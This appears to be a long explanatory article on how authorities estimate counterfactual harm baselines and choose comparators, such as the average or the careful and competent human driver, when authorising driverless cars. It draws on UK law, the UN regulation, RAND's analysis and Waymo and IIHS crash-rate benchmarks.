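# Estimating counterfactual harm baselines when authorising AI systems for deployment

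## What it means to claim that a deployment reduces harm

An authority has to decide whether to permit some AI systems, such as driverless cars or software that reads medical scans, before they go into use. Developers often argue that people will come to less harm with the system than without it. To judge that claim, the authority needs to know how much harm would occur over the same period if the system were not deployed. This quantity is the counterfactual baseline, and estimating it accounts for much of the difficulty in authorising AI systems.

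British law on driverless cars contains two versions of the comparison. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, which will guide decisions on whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that road safety in Great Britain is better with the vehicles in use "than it would otherwise be". The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until a statement has taken effect, which requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament.

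The two aims are different tests rather than stricter and looser versions of one test, as the bill's passage through the House of Lords shows. The bill originally contained only the second aim. In the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Marshalled List of Amendments*, the Labour peer Lord Tunnicliffe proposed to strike out "than it would otherwise be" and to compare the vehicles with the same vehicles "being driven by a careful and competent human driver". Under his wording, the cars and their journeys stay the same and only the driver changes. The government kept the original phrase and used the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Amendments to be Moved on Report* to add the driver standard before it as a separate aim. The Act therefore has one aim that compares drivers and another that compares the world with the vehicles to the world without them.

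A fleet whose cars all drive as well as a careful human may still not reduce harm if most of its passengers used to take the bus. In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the review on which the Act rests, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission point out that a self-driving bus service should be compared with other buses, which are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole. Conversely, a car slightly better than the average driver would save lives if it replaced average drivers, yet it could fall short of the careful driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

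Where autonomous vehicles go matters as much as how they drive. Thomas Ableman, a former director of strategy at Transport for London, told a London Assembly inquiry about Oslo, where they work in the areas with the least public transport and carry people to stations. CILT UK's *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion* reported that the alternative is one more private hire fleet on London's roads. The same car could drive identically in both cities, so it would get the same score on a test of driving in each.

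In *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, the Department for Transport treats the aims as two outcomes and plans to monitor both every year. But it expects the first to deliver the second, reasoning that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will improve road safety overall. That follows if the cars take over journeys that ordinary drivers would have made anyway, and if nobody else on the road comes to more harm as a result. The department's reasoning addresses neither condition, because it is only about driving behaviour.

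### The basic terms

An authorisation is an official decision that a system may be deployed, with or without conditions. For self-driving vehicles in Britain, Parliament gave this power to the transport secretary, who can authorise a single vehicle or a whole type, attach conditions, and later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Each authorisation must specify the "locations and circumstances" in which the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. These form its operating domain, meaning the places, roads, weather or tasks in which a system may work. For example, a car might qualify for motorways but not town centres.

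Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm can occur, such as miles driven, patients seen or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. Mobileye, a developer of driving systems, told the Law Commissions that an average human driver has an accident once every 50,000 hours, while two road-safety bodies suggested counting collisions per million miles. The choice of unit matters because a slow car covers fewer miles in an hour, so it looks safer when harm is measured per hour than per mile.

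A comparator is the person, product or practice whose record stands in for the counterfactual baseline. The careful and competent driver is one comparator, and a city's existing buses could be another. A comparator can be a useful standard even if it is a poor forecast of what would happen without the deployment. If Britain refused driverless cars, for example, some drivers would still be careless or incompetent.

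### Why nobody observes the baseline

Before launch, an authority can observe the roads without the system but has little idea how the system will perform at scale. HORIBA MIRA, an engineering firm, told the Law Commissions that it had never been feasible, before wide commercial use, to compare a new transport system's accident rate with its predecessor's, and gave railways and canals as an example. After launch, the system builds up a record, but the authority can no longer observe what would have happened on the roads if it had refused authorisation.

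Comparing the years before launch with the years after isolates a deployment's effect only if nothing else would have changed, and the British government plans large changes in road safety. The Department for Transport notes that a strategy published in January 2026 set a target of cutting the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65% by 2035, measured from 2022 to 2024. If the starting figure is 100 and other measures alone would meet the target, the counterfactual baseline for 2035 is 35. A deployment that left the figure at 40 would then have increased the number of people killed or seriously injured, even though a before-and-after comparison would show a 60% fall.

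The authority cannot adopt 35 as the baseline either, because it is a target, and the strategy behind it already includes some benefit from safe automated vehicles. It therefore doesn't forecast road harm without them. Past trends suggest a much higher baseline. Baroness Randerson, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the Lords in January 2024 that road safety had improved little in the previous 10 or 15 years, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *All 12 contributions to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Ministerial Extracts Only)*. If that trend continued to 2035, the baseline would stay close to 100. With a range that wide, the choice of baseline alone could decide whether a deployment counts as a success.

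Record-keeping also changes. The Department for Transport says that data problems at some police forces have made collision figures unreliable for local comparisons, though they probably have little effect on national trends. This matters because early fleets will be local. If a city's police change how they record collisions in the year a fleet arrives, the figures may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the cars.

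### Relative and absolute claims

Both of the Act's aims are relative, because they require less harm, or no more harm, than some alternative would cause. An absolute claim is that harm will not exceed a fixed limit, whatever the alternative. Examples include the proposal to the Law Commissions for a set collision rate per million miles, and Transport for London's goal of eliminating deaths and serious injuries from the capital's transport network by 2041, where the limit is zero.

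A numerical standard can still be relative. For example, the Department for Transport considered requiring "x% fewer collisions than human drivers". It decided against any numerical target, partly because early British fleets of self-driving vehicles will be too small to give statistically significant results, and partly because collision figures arrive too late to inform authorisation.

An absolute limit has a large practical advantage because checking it requires only the system's own record, not an estimate of a counterfactual. But it does not account for what the system replaces. A limit of one injury per million miles would admit a car with a rate of 0.9 that draws passengers from buses with a rate of 0.2, and would exclude a car with a rate of 1.1 that replaces drivers with a rate of 2.

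Relative claims have a different weakness, which is that they can become false even if the system doesn't change. If human driving improves as much as the 2035 target implies, a self-driving car that reduces harm in its first year on the road may increase it a decade later.

In practice, lawmakers and industry tend to combine the two. Under section 1 of the Act, a vehicle drives safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard". The phrase contains no comparator, but the transport secretary must assess whether a vehicle meets the standard with particular regard to the safety principles, and therefore to their relative aims. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, which the Department for Transport wants to follow, likewise requires manufacturers to show that a system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human. The Society of Motor Manufacturers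 and Traders, the British industry body, proposed to the Law Commissions "a positive risk balance while avoiding unreasonable risks". A positive risk balance means fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers cause. The Law Commissions found that consultees saw this as the minimum acceptable standard.

The Law Commissions worried that a low relative standard would tolerate occasional collisions as bad as those caused by drunk or disqualified drivers, as long as total harm was low enough. A separate limit on unreasonable risk gives an authority grounds to refuse a car that causes such collisions, even when its average safety is good.

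British rail operators must keep risk "as low as reasonably practical". Lord Tunnicliffe, who once ran a railway, called the careful-driver standard "the natural equivalent" in the debate that Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Debate* (2024) reproduces. The resemblance is loose, because a railway that is already safer than every alternative must still make any further improvements that are reasonably practical, whereas a car only has to match the careful driver.

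### The net effect

The net effect of a deployment is total harm with it minus total harm without it, including harm to people outside the system. A negative figure means the deployment reduces harm.

Take the activity that the system enters, such as taxi travel in a city. Let r0 be the harm rate and E0 the exposure without the system, and let r1 and E1 be the same quantities with it. If human drivers still make some of the journeys, r1 is the average across both kinds of driving. Let S be the change in harm to others, outside that activity. Harm within the activity moves from r0E0 to r1E1, so the net effect is r1E1 − r0E0 + S. Adding and subtracting r1E0 gives a more useful form:

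**Net effect = (r1 − r0)E0 + r1(E1 − E0) + S**

The first term is the change in the harm rate, applied to activity that would have happened anyway. Developers usually mean this term when they call a system safer. The second term is the harm from additional activity at the new rate, and it is negative if the system reduces activity. S covers everything else, such as a patient who dies because a stalled driverless taxi blocked an ambulance. It must exclude injuries already counted in r1, such as those of a cyclist whom a taxi hits, so that each injury is counted only once.

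Here is an invented case. A city's taxis drive 100 million miles a year and injure two people per million miles, or 200 people in all. A driverless fleet replaces them and injures 1.6 people per million miles, a fifth fewer. Fares fall, and the fleet covers 130 million miles. Some of the new passengers have left the bus, which prevents two injuries on buses, but stalled cars delay ambulances and six people come to harm as a result, so S is +4. The calculation runs:

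- Change in the harm rate: (1.6 − 2) × 100 = −40
- Additional miles: 1.6 × 30 = +48
- Harm to others: +4
- Net effect: +12

The city has 12 more injuries a year than it would otherwise have had, although each taxi mile has become safer. If careful and competent drivers would have injured 1.7 people per million miles on the same roads, this fleet meets the Act's first aim but works against the second in this city. If the fleet instead injured 1.9 people per million miles, with the mileage still at 100 million and S at zero, the city would avoid ten injuries a year, but the fleet would fail the driver test.

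The split between the first two terms is partly a convention. An analyst could apply the change in rate to all 130 million miles and the old rate to the additional miles, which gives −52 and +60 instead of −40 and +48. The sum is 8 either way, but "injuries avoided" rises from 40 to 52 with no change in the facts, so anyone who quotes such a figure should state which miles it covers.

The identity also handles one kind of harm at a time, so deaths and minor injuries need separate sums or explicit weights. And because it yields a total, it can hide increased harm to some groups. Baroness Randerson worried that safer motorways might mask more injuries among cyclists and pedestrians.

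The best-known safety figures for driverless cars mainly concern the first term. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, covering 56.7 million miles with no human driver up to January 2025, and writes that the fleet "caused an 85% reduction in serious injury crashes". Waymo compared its own crash rate with a human benchmark for the same distance. If the benchmark resembles the driving that the cars replaced, this is strong evidence that r1 was below r0 on those American roads. The number of serious crashes in the cities where Waymo operated also depends on E1 and S, which the 85% figure does not include.

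The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found considerable uncertainty around many of the claimed benefits. The committee was unconvinced that results from American cities would carry over to London's road network. It also heard evidence of disjointed encounters between driverless cars and the emergency services, which is the sort of harm that belongs in S. When it reported in October 2026, no company had launched a fully driverless passenger service in Europe, so r1, E1 and S were all still forecasts for London.

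## Which alternative an AI system should be compared with

For a driverless taxi, an authority has to decide whose driving r0 describes before it can estimate r0, the harm rate without the system. There are at least six candidates.

The average driver represents everyone now on the road, including drunk and disqualified drivers. Comparing a self-driving car with this average shows whether fewer people would be harmed if the car took over a typical mile of driving. A comparison with a careful and competent driver shows whether the car drives as well as the law expects a person to drive. The Law Commissions saw a large difference between the two standards, because careful and competent drivers cause very few accidents.

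An attentive, unimpaired driver falls in between. An analyst can approximate one from real crash records by leaving out deaths and injuries caused by drivers who were unlicensed, disqualified, drugged or over the alcohol limit, as the Law Commissions suggested. Waymo also uses a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on"), which Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) describes as a hypothetical human who is always attentive and never tired. Comparing a car with NIEON shows whether the car handles sudden danger better than an alert person would.

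Thatcham Research, the British motor insurers' research centre, proposed comparing automated vehicles with a competent human driving a vehicle that has the most advanced driver assistance available in the UK, switched on. Robotaxis tend to be new cars, so comparing them with all cars on the road attributes to automation the safety benefits of brakes and airbags that a human driver could also have had.

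Robotaxis most directly replace professional ride-hail drivers, so those drivers' record may be the best forecast of what would happen if the authority refused permission. Professional driving is also a standard in its own right. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, points out that people judge a bus driver who hits a pupil near a school much more severely than an ordinary motorist who does the same.

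The sixth candidate is the best automated system already available. It matters once a city has one driverless fleet and a second developer applies, because some of its passengers would otherwise have used the first fleet.

### One crash, several verdicts

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Parents were dropping off children, a crossing guard was on duty, and cars were double-parked. The child ran out from behind a parked SUV, and the robotaxi braked before hitting them. The child had minor injuries and walked away. Waymo said that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed, and that the event therefore demonstrated "the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver".

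Miller thinks that claim is almost certainly true. But Phil Koopman, who has researched self-driving safety for decades, argues that a careful driver would have slowed down before any child appeared. An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose a child runs out 12 metres ahead, and every vehicle slows at 8 metres per second squared once it starts braking.

| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Reaction time | Result |
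|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted human | 25 mph | 1.5 seconds | Hits the child at 25 mph |
| Attentive human | 25 mph | 1 second | Hits the child at 24 mph |
| Attentive human with fast automatic braking | 25 mph | 0.5 seconds | Hits the child at 11 mph |
| Robotaxi | 25 mph | 0.5 seconds | Hits the child at 11 mph |
| Careful and competent human | 15 mph | 1 second | Stops 2.5 metres short |
| More cautious robotaxi | 15 mph | 0.5 seconds | Stops 5.8 metres short |

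The robotaxi in the fourth row does much better than either human without automatic braking, but no better than the human with it. It does worse than the careful human, who reacts half a second later but was already driving more slowly. Comparing reactions alone would not show this, because it holds the approach speed fixed.

A professional driver held to the standard Miller describes would also have slowed down. Only data could show whether a city's ride-hail drivers actually do so near schools. The table has no row for the average driver because the average covers thousands of school runs by distracted, attentive and careful people, and one crash cannot show whether a fleet does better than that.

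Judging the approach speed invites hindsight. After any crash, somebody can say that the car should have been going more slowly, and then no developer could defend its system. Miller replies that in Santa Monica the warnings were there beforehand, and that any experienced driver would have recognised them. He worries more that, after many such inquiries, explanations of individual crashes could become informal rules and then grounds for liability, until operators avoided busy streets altogether. He would specify in advance the places where cars must take extra care, such as school zones during opening hours. For everywhere else, he wants operators to disclose what the car perceived and did, and regulators to state that a bad outcome does not automatically imply fault.

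### How Britain chose

The Law Commissions offered consultees three standards. Of 89 respondents, 24 preferred "safer than the average human driver", 22 preferred "as safe as a competent and careful human driver", and five preferred "as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident". The other 38 proposed variations or different approaches. Supporters of the fault-accident standard thought it would be easier to quantify. Some consultees wanted a fixed safety margin over human drivers, ranging from 5% to 75%.

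With opinion so divided, the Law Commissions concluded that the choice was political and that ministers should make it. But they did decide that the car should be compared with British drivers. Some American states and EU countries have road death rates more than four times Great Britain's, so a car could be safer than the average driver there and still be less safe than the average driver in Britain.

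Parliament then wrote the careful and competent driver into the 2024 Act, but left ministers to choose between a level of safety "equivalent to" that driver's and a higher one. In its June 2026 consultation, the Department for Transport proposed the equivalent level. It argued that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that people suggested many of the same behaviours for one as for careful and competent driving. It also expected that demanding more than the international rules require would delay deployment and its safety benefits.

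The argument about delay is the stronger of the two. The department also reports that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, so a missing definition can't by itself rule out a higher standard. Public opinion doesn't clearly support the department's position either. A survey by DG Cities, an urban innovation company, found that a higher standard could significantly increase support for the vehicles. Participants in the department's workshops moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was above average.

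The draft principles define the standard by behaviour, covering vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. The department favours this approach because most people already describe good driving that way, and because an examiner can test behaviour before launch, when there is too little data to check a numerical target. The same list can later help officials judge whether a car behaved acceptably in a particular collision. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-certification agencies have already adapted the framework used to assess driving examiners so that it can be applied to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving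 examiners.

Behavioural tests suit the school example, because an examiner can watch whether a car slows down near parked vehicles and children. However, the department also infers that cars which behave this way will collectively be as safe as careful humans. A car might pass every test and still have a rare fault that no careful human shares.

The draft still allows a developer to compare its vehicle with human drivers. Under Principle 10, the data should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should sufficiently represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Such a driver could still approach the school at 25 mph if the limit allowed it. The requirement to anticipate hazards comes from a different principle, so a developer that met only the data requirement would be using a lower standard than the careful driver.

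### The United Nations regulation

The same standard is about to become international. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted rules for automated driving systems that include it, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules also require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems and to monitor how their vehicles perform after launch.

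The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to the report in Global Issues, it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the legal process is slower. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the relevant treaty object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of adoption. That points to entry into force at the end of January 2027, which fits the date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

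A parallel text, called a global technical regulation, covers countries in a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States. It has no direct effect on vehicles. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text. China is already writing mandatory national standards that build on it, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

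The regulation treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept", which leaves manufacturers to turn it into something they can test. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, whether they use a reference driver, a set of behaviours or some other approach. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises this proposal and also records another version, which adds that no single approach is presumed better. Under that wording, one company could compare its car with a model of an alert driver's reactions while another showed that its car slows down near schools. Both could claim to meet the same standard, so an authority needs to read each company's explanation as closely as its results.

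### Railways and Germany

European railway engineering has a rule for comparing systems rather than drivers, called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". The railway standard EN 50126 includes it among its principles for accepting risk. A new transport system must offer an overall level of risk at least as good as that of any equivalent existing system. Because the comparison is of overall risk, a designer can accept more risk from one hazard in return for less from another.

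The rule would tighten automatically if applied to robotaxis. The first fleet would have to match human-driven taxis, and once it proved safer, the next would have to match the first fleet. The best available automated system would thus become the comparator without anyone having to choose a percentage. The choice of comparator would still depend heavily on what counts as "equivalent". A developer could argue that a fleet on quiet suburban roads is not equivalent to one in a city centre.

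In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry concluded that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they are expected to reduce harm compared with human driving. This condition, called a positive risk balance, is Germany's best-known formula. It doesn't specify which human drivers to compare with or how much harm must fall. On a natural reading, a car 1% safer than the average driver would pass. The robotaxi in the fourth row of the table might also pass and still hit the child.

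### The argument for accepting the average driver

The best-known defence of a low bar comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, then researchers at the American research institute RAND, in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Human drivers kill a great many people, including more than 37,000 on American roads in 2016.
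2. A car slightly safer than the average driver prevents some of those deaths on the miles it takes over.
3. Automated cars improve as they drive more, so an early launch leads sooner to very safe cars.
4. People take decades to replace their cars, so a late launch also postpones the time when most miles are automated.
5. Launching slightly better cars early therefore saves more lives in the long run than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

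Kalra and Groves tested the conclusion in a model with 500 scenarios. An early launch saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in most it also saved more in the near term. In one example, cars 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators instead wait for nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and spread faster, the total is 580,000.

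The conclusion depends mostly on the third and fourth premises. Suppose there would be 37,000 deaths a year without automation. Cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of miles would prevent about 185 deaths a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of miles would prevent about 26,600. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the later fleet, and the early cars, which only just meet the low safety standard, matter if they make that fleet arrive sooner.

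If a stricter bar delayed the whole process by two years, the loss by a fixed end date would be two years of the mature fleet's benefit, or about 53,000 lives on these figures. If developers could improve just as quickly in limited trials and then expand as planned, the loss would be a few hundred lives. The disagreement about comparators is therefore partly a factual one about how much developers learn from full deployment and how much a stricter bar slows adoption. RAND's two examples compare a 10% improvement with near perfection after a 20-year delay. They don't resolve the disagreement, because the careful and competent standard may require a much shorter delay.

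The learning premise can also justify more than most people would accept. RAND's *When Will We Know Self-Driving Cars Are Safe?* (2016) notes an argument for allowing cars that are less safe than the average driver, if early use would improve them quickly enough. Some people would die so that others could be safer later. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes a comparison with medicine, in which a company testing a cancer drug can't sidestep the rules on trials by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway. He finds the arguments on both sides compelling.

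Kalra herself thought the right bar was probably somewhere between just better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said this had not influenced the work.

### Ten times safer

Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people bereaved or affected by serious road injuries, wants a much higher standard. It argues in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) that measuring driverless cars against human drivers is like judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt, because human driving is the problem the cars are supposed to solve.

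*Safety First, Always*, a June 2026 proposal by Families for Safe Streets, sets two conditions for full commercial deployment. A system must cut rates of deaths, injuries and crashes at least tenfold compared with human drivers, averaged across its authorised operating domains and weighted by exposure. It must also be no worse than human drivers in any single domain. Without the second condition, good results on easy roads could hide bad results elsewhere. For example, if the human rate were 1 everywhere, a fleet with a rate of 0.04 on 95% of its miles and 1.2 on the rest would average 0.098, which passes the tenfold test even though the fleet is 20% worse than humans on some roads.

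Miller contributed to the proposal and supports it. In Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), he says that at least one company has already reached the tenfold level, citing Waymo's figures of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human benchmarks. A tenfold improvement is a 90% reduction, so the serious-injury figure meets that level, but an 82% reduction is only about a 5.6-fold improvement. If the rule applies to each kind of crash separately, as its wording suggests, even Waymo, the industry leader, has not met it.

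That makes the reply about delay harder to dismiss. A system five times safer than human drivers would prevent four in five of the injuries on the miles it took over, yet the rule would keep it out of full deployment. The proposal includes staged certification to reduce this harm. Less safe systems could enter supervised pilots, with example thresholds of twice and four times as safe as human drivers. Pilots would let developers keep learning, which answers part of RAND's third premise. But humans would still drive most miles in the meantime, and the proposal does not show how quickly a developer could progress from four times safer than human drivers to ten times safer.

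Miller answers the argument about delay differently, saying that it would justify deploying any system that beats the average, however it behaves around children. He is right that average safety is not enough on its own, but that supports requiring careful driving near schools more directly than it supports a factor of ten. A system could be ten times safer on average mostly because it avoids drunken crashes at night, whereas the careful and competent standard applies to the school run.

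A high bar makes more sense once a safer fleet is already operating. Suppose human taxi drivers injure two people per million miles, an established driverless fleet injures 0.4, and a newcomer would injure 1.6. Each million miles the newcomer takes from human drivers prevents 0.4 injuries, but each million it takes from the established fleet adds 1.2. If more than a quarter of its miles come from that fleet, the newcomer increases total injuries, even though it is 20% safer than human drivers. However, requiring every newcomer to match the leader could give the leader a monopoly. Miller sees the supervised stages as a way to preserve competition.

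### Baselines that move

Every comparator in this section describes the alternative at a particular time, even if that time isn't stated. As human driving gets safer, partly because driver assistance keeps improving, a comparison with human drivers made at authorisation goes out of date.

Suppose human drivers injure two people per million miles in the first year, and the rate falls by 4% a year. A driverless fleet injures 1.6 per million miles and never improves. At launch it is 20% safer than human drivers, but from its seventh year it is more dangerous. If it drives a million miles a year for ten years, it appears to prevent four injuries when compared with the first-year human rate. It prevents about 0.8 when compared with the rate human drivers would have had each year.

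A baseline drawn from old data is already out of date on the first day of deployment. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, objected to draft rules that would have let developers set their safety targets from existing accident data without requiring it to be recent. It warned that using decades-old national figures to approve a service such as automated valet parking could make roads less safe. It wanted developers to use recent data for the same area and type of service, and to set a target higher than current safety performance.

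Driverless cars can also improve through software updates, and RAND's argument depends on this improvement. Its example uses a fixed comparator, with the cars of 2035 being 90% safer than "today's human drivers", although RAND's model also allows the safety of conventional cars to vary. A forecast that assumes only driverless cars will improve will overstate their benefit, and the opposite assumption will understate it.

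An authority can deal with this by updating the comparator over time. The Law Commissions suggested a standard that rises by a set percentage every five years over two decades. Bryan Reimer of MIT proposed starting at 5% better than human drivers and adding 5% every other year. With a fixed schedule, developers know what to expect, but the standard may rise faster or slower than human driving improves. Thatcham's comparator, a competent driver in the best-equipped car on sale, follows the technology more closely. The authority would have to recalculate that driver's harm rate for each new generation of cars, and apply the result to driverless vehicles already on the road as well as to new applications.

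## Turning a comparator into a number

To calculate a harm rate, an analyst needs the number of harmful events and the number of miles driven. For human drivers, police forces record the crashes, while highway agencies estimate the miles from traffic counts. This limits the choice of comparator. A rate for sober drivers would require removing drunk drivers' crashes and miles, but American mileage data rarely identify those miles. According to Waymo, no public source gives both crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes. The main studies of Waymo's fleet therefore compare it with all drivers in roughly the same area, including drunk and distracted ones.

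Even for this comparator, published rates differ widely. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, puts the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Most of the difference comes from choices any analyst has to make, and neither figure is a mistake.

### Building the benchmark

In 2025, researchers from Waymo, IIHS and elsewhere published RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a checklist for studies that compare automated and human crash rates. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), analysts using RAVE should make crash outcomes and exposure comparable between automated and human driving, and account for geography, road type and operating conditions.

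The analyst first has to choose an outcome, because robotaxi companies and motorists report different things. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report every contact that caused any damage or injury. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph in 41% of the collisions Waymo reported. Motorists mostly report crashes to the police only when the damage exceeds a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and $300 in Arizona. Comparing all of a fleet's contacts with the crashes in police records therefore makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

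The definition of a crash can change the crash rate by a factor of ten or more. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) included minor contacts and found 14 to 64 crashes per million miles across human-driven, supervised and driverless fleets in San Francisco. IIHS counted only crashes that a person would probably report and found 1.56 per million miles for Waymo in the same city.

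Injuries and airbag deployments are easier to match across the two kinds of record, so Waymo concentrates on those. It has stopped comparing minor damage. Under NHTSA's revised rules, a company must report damage below $1,000 if its car hit another vehicle, but not if another vehicle hit its car. Waymo points out that no human crash data are collected under such a rule. But serious outcomes are rare, so it takes longer to get precise results.

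The next choice is which roads to include. Waymo's fleet has driven mostly on surface streets, so both Waymo and IIHS leave freeways out of the human data. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so excluding them raises the human rate. This is fair as long as the fleet stays off freeways too. Once it uses them regularly, a surface-street benchmark would make the fleet look safer than it is compared with human drivers. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) extends Waymo's benchmarks to freeways for that reason. The human rate also varies widely by city. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix, less than a third of its San Francisco figure.

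A less obvious choice is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo explains the difference with two human-driven cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But two vehicles crashed in those 200 miles, so the rate of crashed vehicles is 1 per 100 miles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with a car outside its fleet, its rate is also 1 per 100 miles. An analyst who compared that rate with the figure of 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the robotaxi crashes twice as often as the human drivers.

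This mistake is easy to make because official summaries often list crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Using the crash rate would understate the human rate by more than 40%.

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities and that it can't easily put a confidence interval on the correction. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries. If some of those crashes also go unreported, these rates are too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

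The last adjustment concerns where in a city the fleet drives. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all of them at Waymo, divide each area into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculate a human crash rate for each. They then average those rates using the fleet's mileage as the weights:

**Weighted benchmark = sum over cells of (fleet miles × human crash rate) ÷ total fleet miles**

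Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 1.6. If a robotaxi fleet does three-fifths of its driving downtown, the right benchmark is 2.8, because that is the rate human drivers would have with the fleet's mix of miles.

Robotaxis tend to drive in the busy parts of a city, because that is where passengers want them. Chen and colleagues found that weighting the human crash rate by where robotaxis drive raised it by 10% to 47% in San Francisco, depending on how serious the crashes were, and by 12% to 20% in Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix. In Los Angeles the effect ranged from a 7% fall to a 34% rise. They could adjust for time of day only in San Francisco, where it changed the benchmark by between −2% and +16%. Waymo's published comparison doesn't adjust for time of day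 because its human mileage data are annual averages.

The weighting assumes that a human on the fleet's routes would crash as often as other drivers in the same cell. Ride-hail driving involves frequent kerbside stops, which could make it riskier, but professional drivers may be more careful. Mileage data for ride-hail drivers would settle the question, but they are not public.

### What IIHS found by reading crash reports

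Waymo handles under-reporting by adding crashes to the human count, whereas IIHS removed minor crashes from the fleet's count. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 reports that companies sent NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After merging duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They excluded 239 that happened away from public roads, were not really crashes or occurred while a human was driving, and two more with incomplete descriptions.

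For the remaining 736 crashes, they read the companies' narratives and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They tried to ignore the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. A judgement stood if two of the three authors agreed, and all three discussed the rest. They classed 80 crashes as reportable and 79 as maybe reportable, and counted both groups.

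Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. The cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Waymo therefore had 68% fewer crashes per mile (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with injuries the reduction was 81%, but only 14 Waymo crashes involved injuries.

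The confidence interval accounts for chance but not for errors in judging which crashes were reportable, and those matter more here. Only 25 of the 64 crashes counted as reportable were classified with certainty. Counting those alone gives a rate of 0.50 per million miles, 88% below the human rate. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample gives 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match human drivers, so 139 of the 308 excluded crashes would have to have been reportable.

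Errors on that scale seem unlikely. Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements by looking for signs of police involvement in the crash reports. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of those they had judged possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. If that 16% also held for driverless Waymos, and every crash in it should have been counted, there would be about 49 more crashes and the rate would rise to 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

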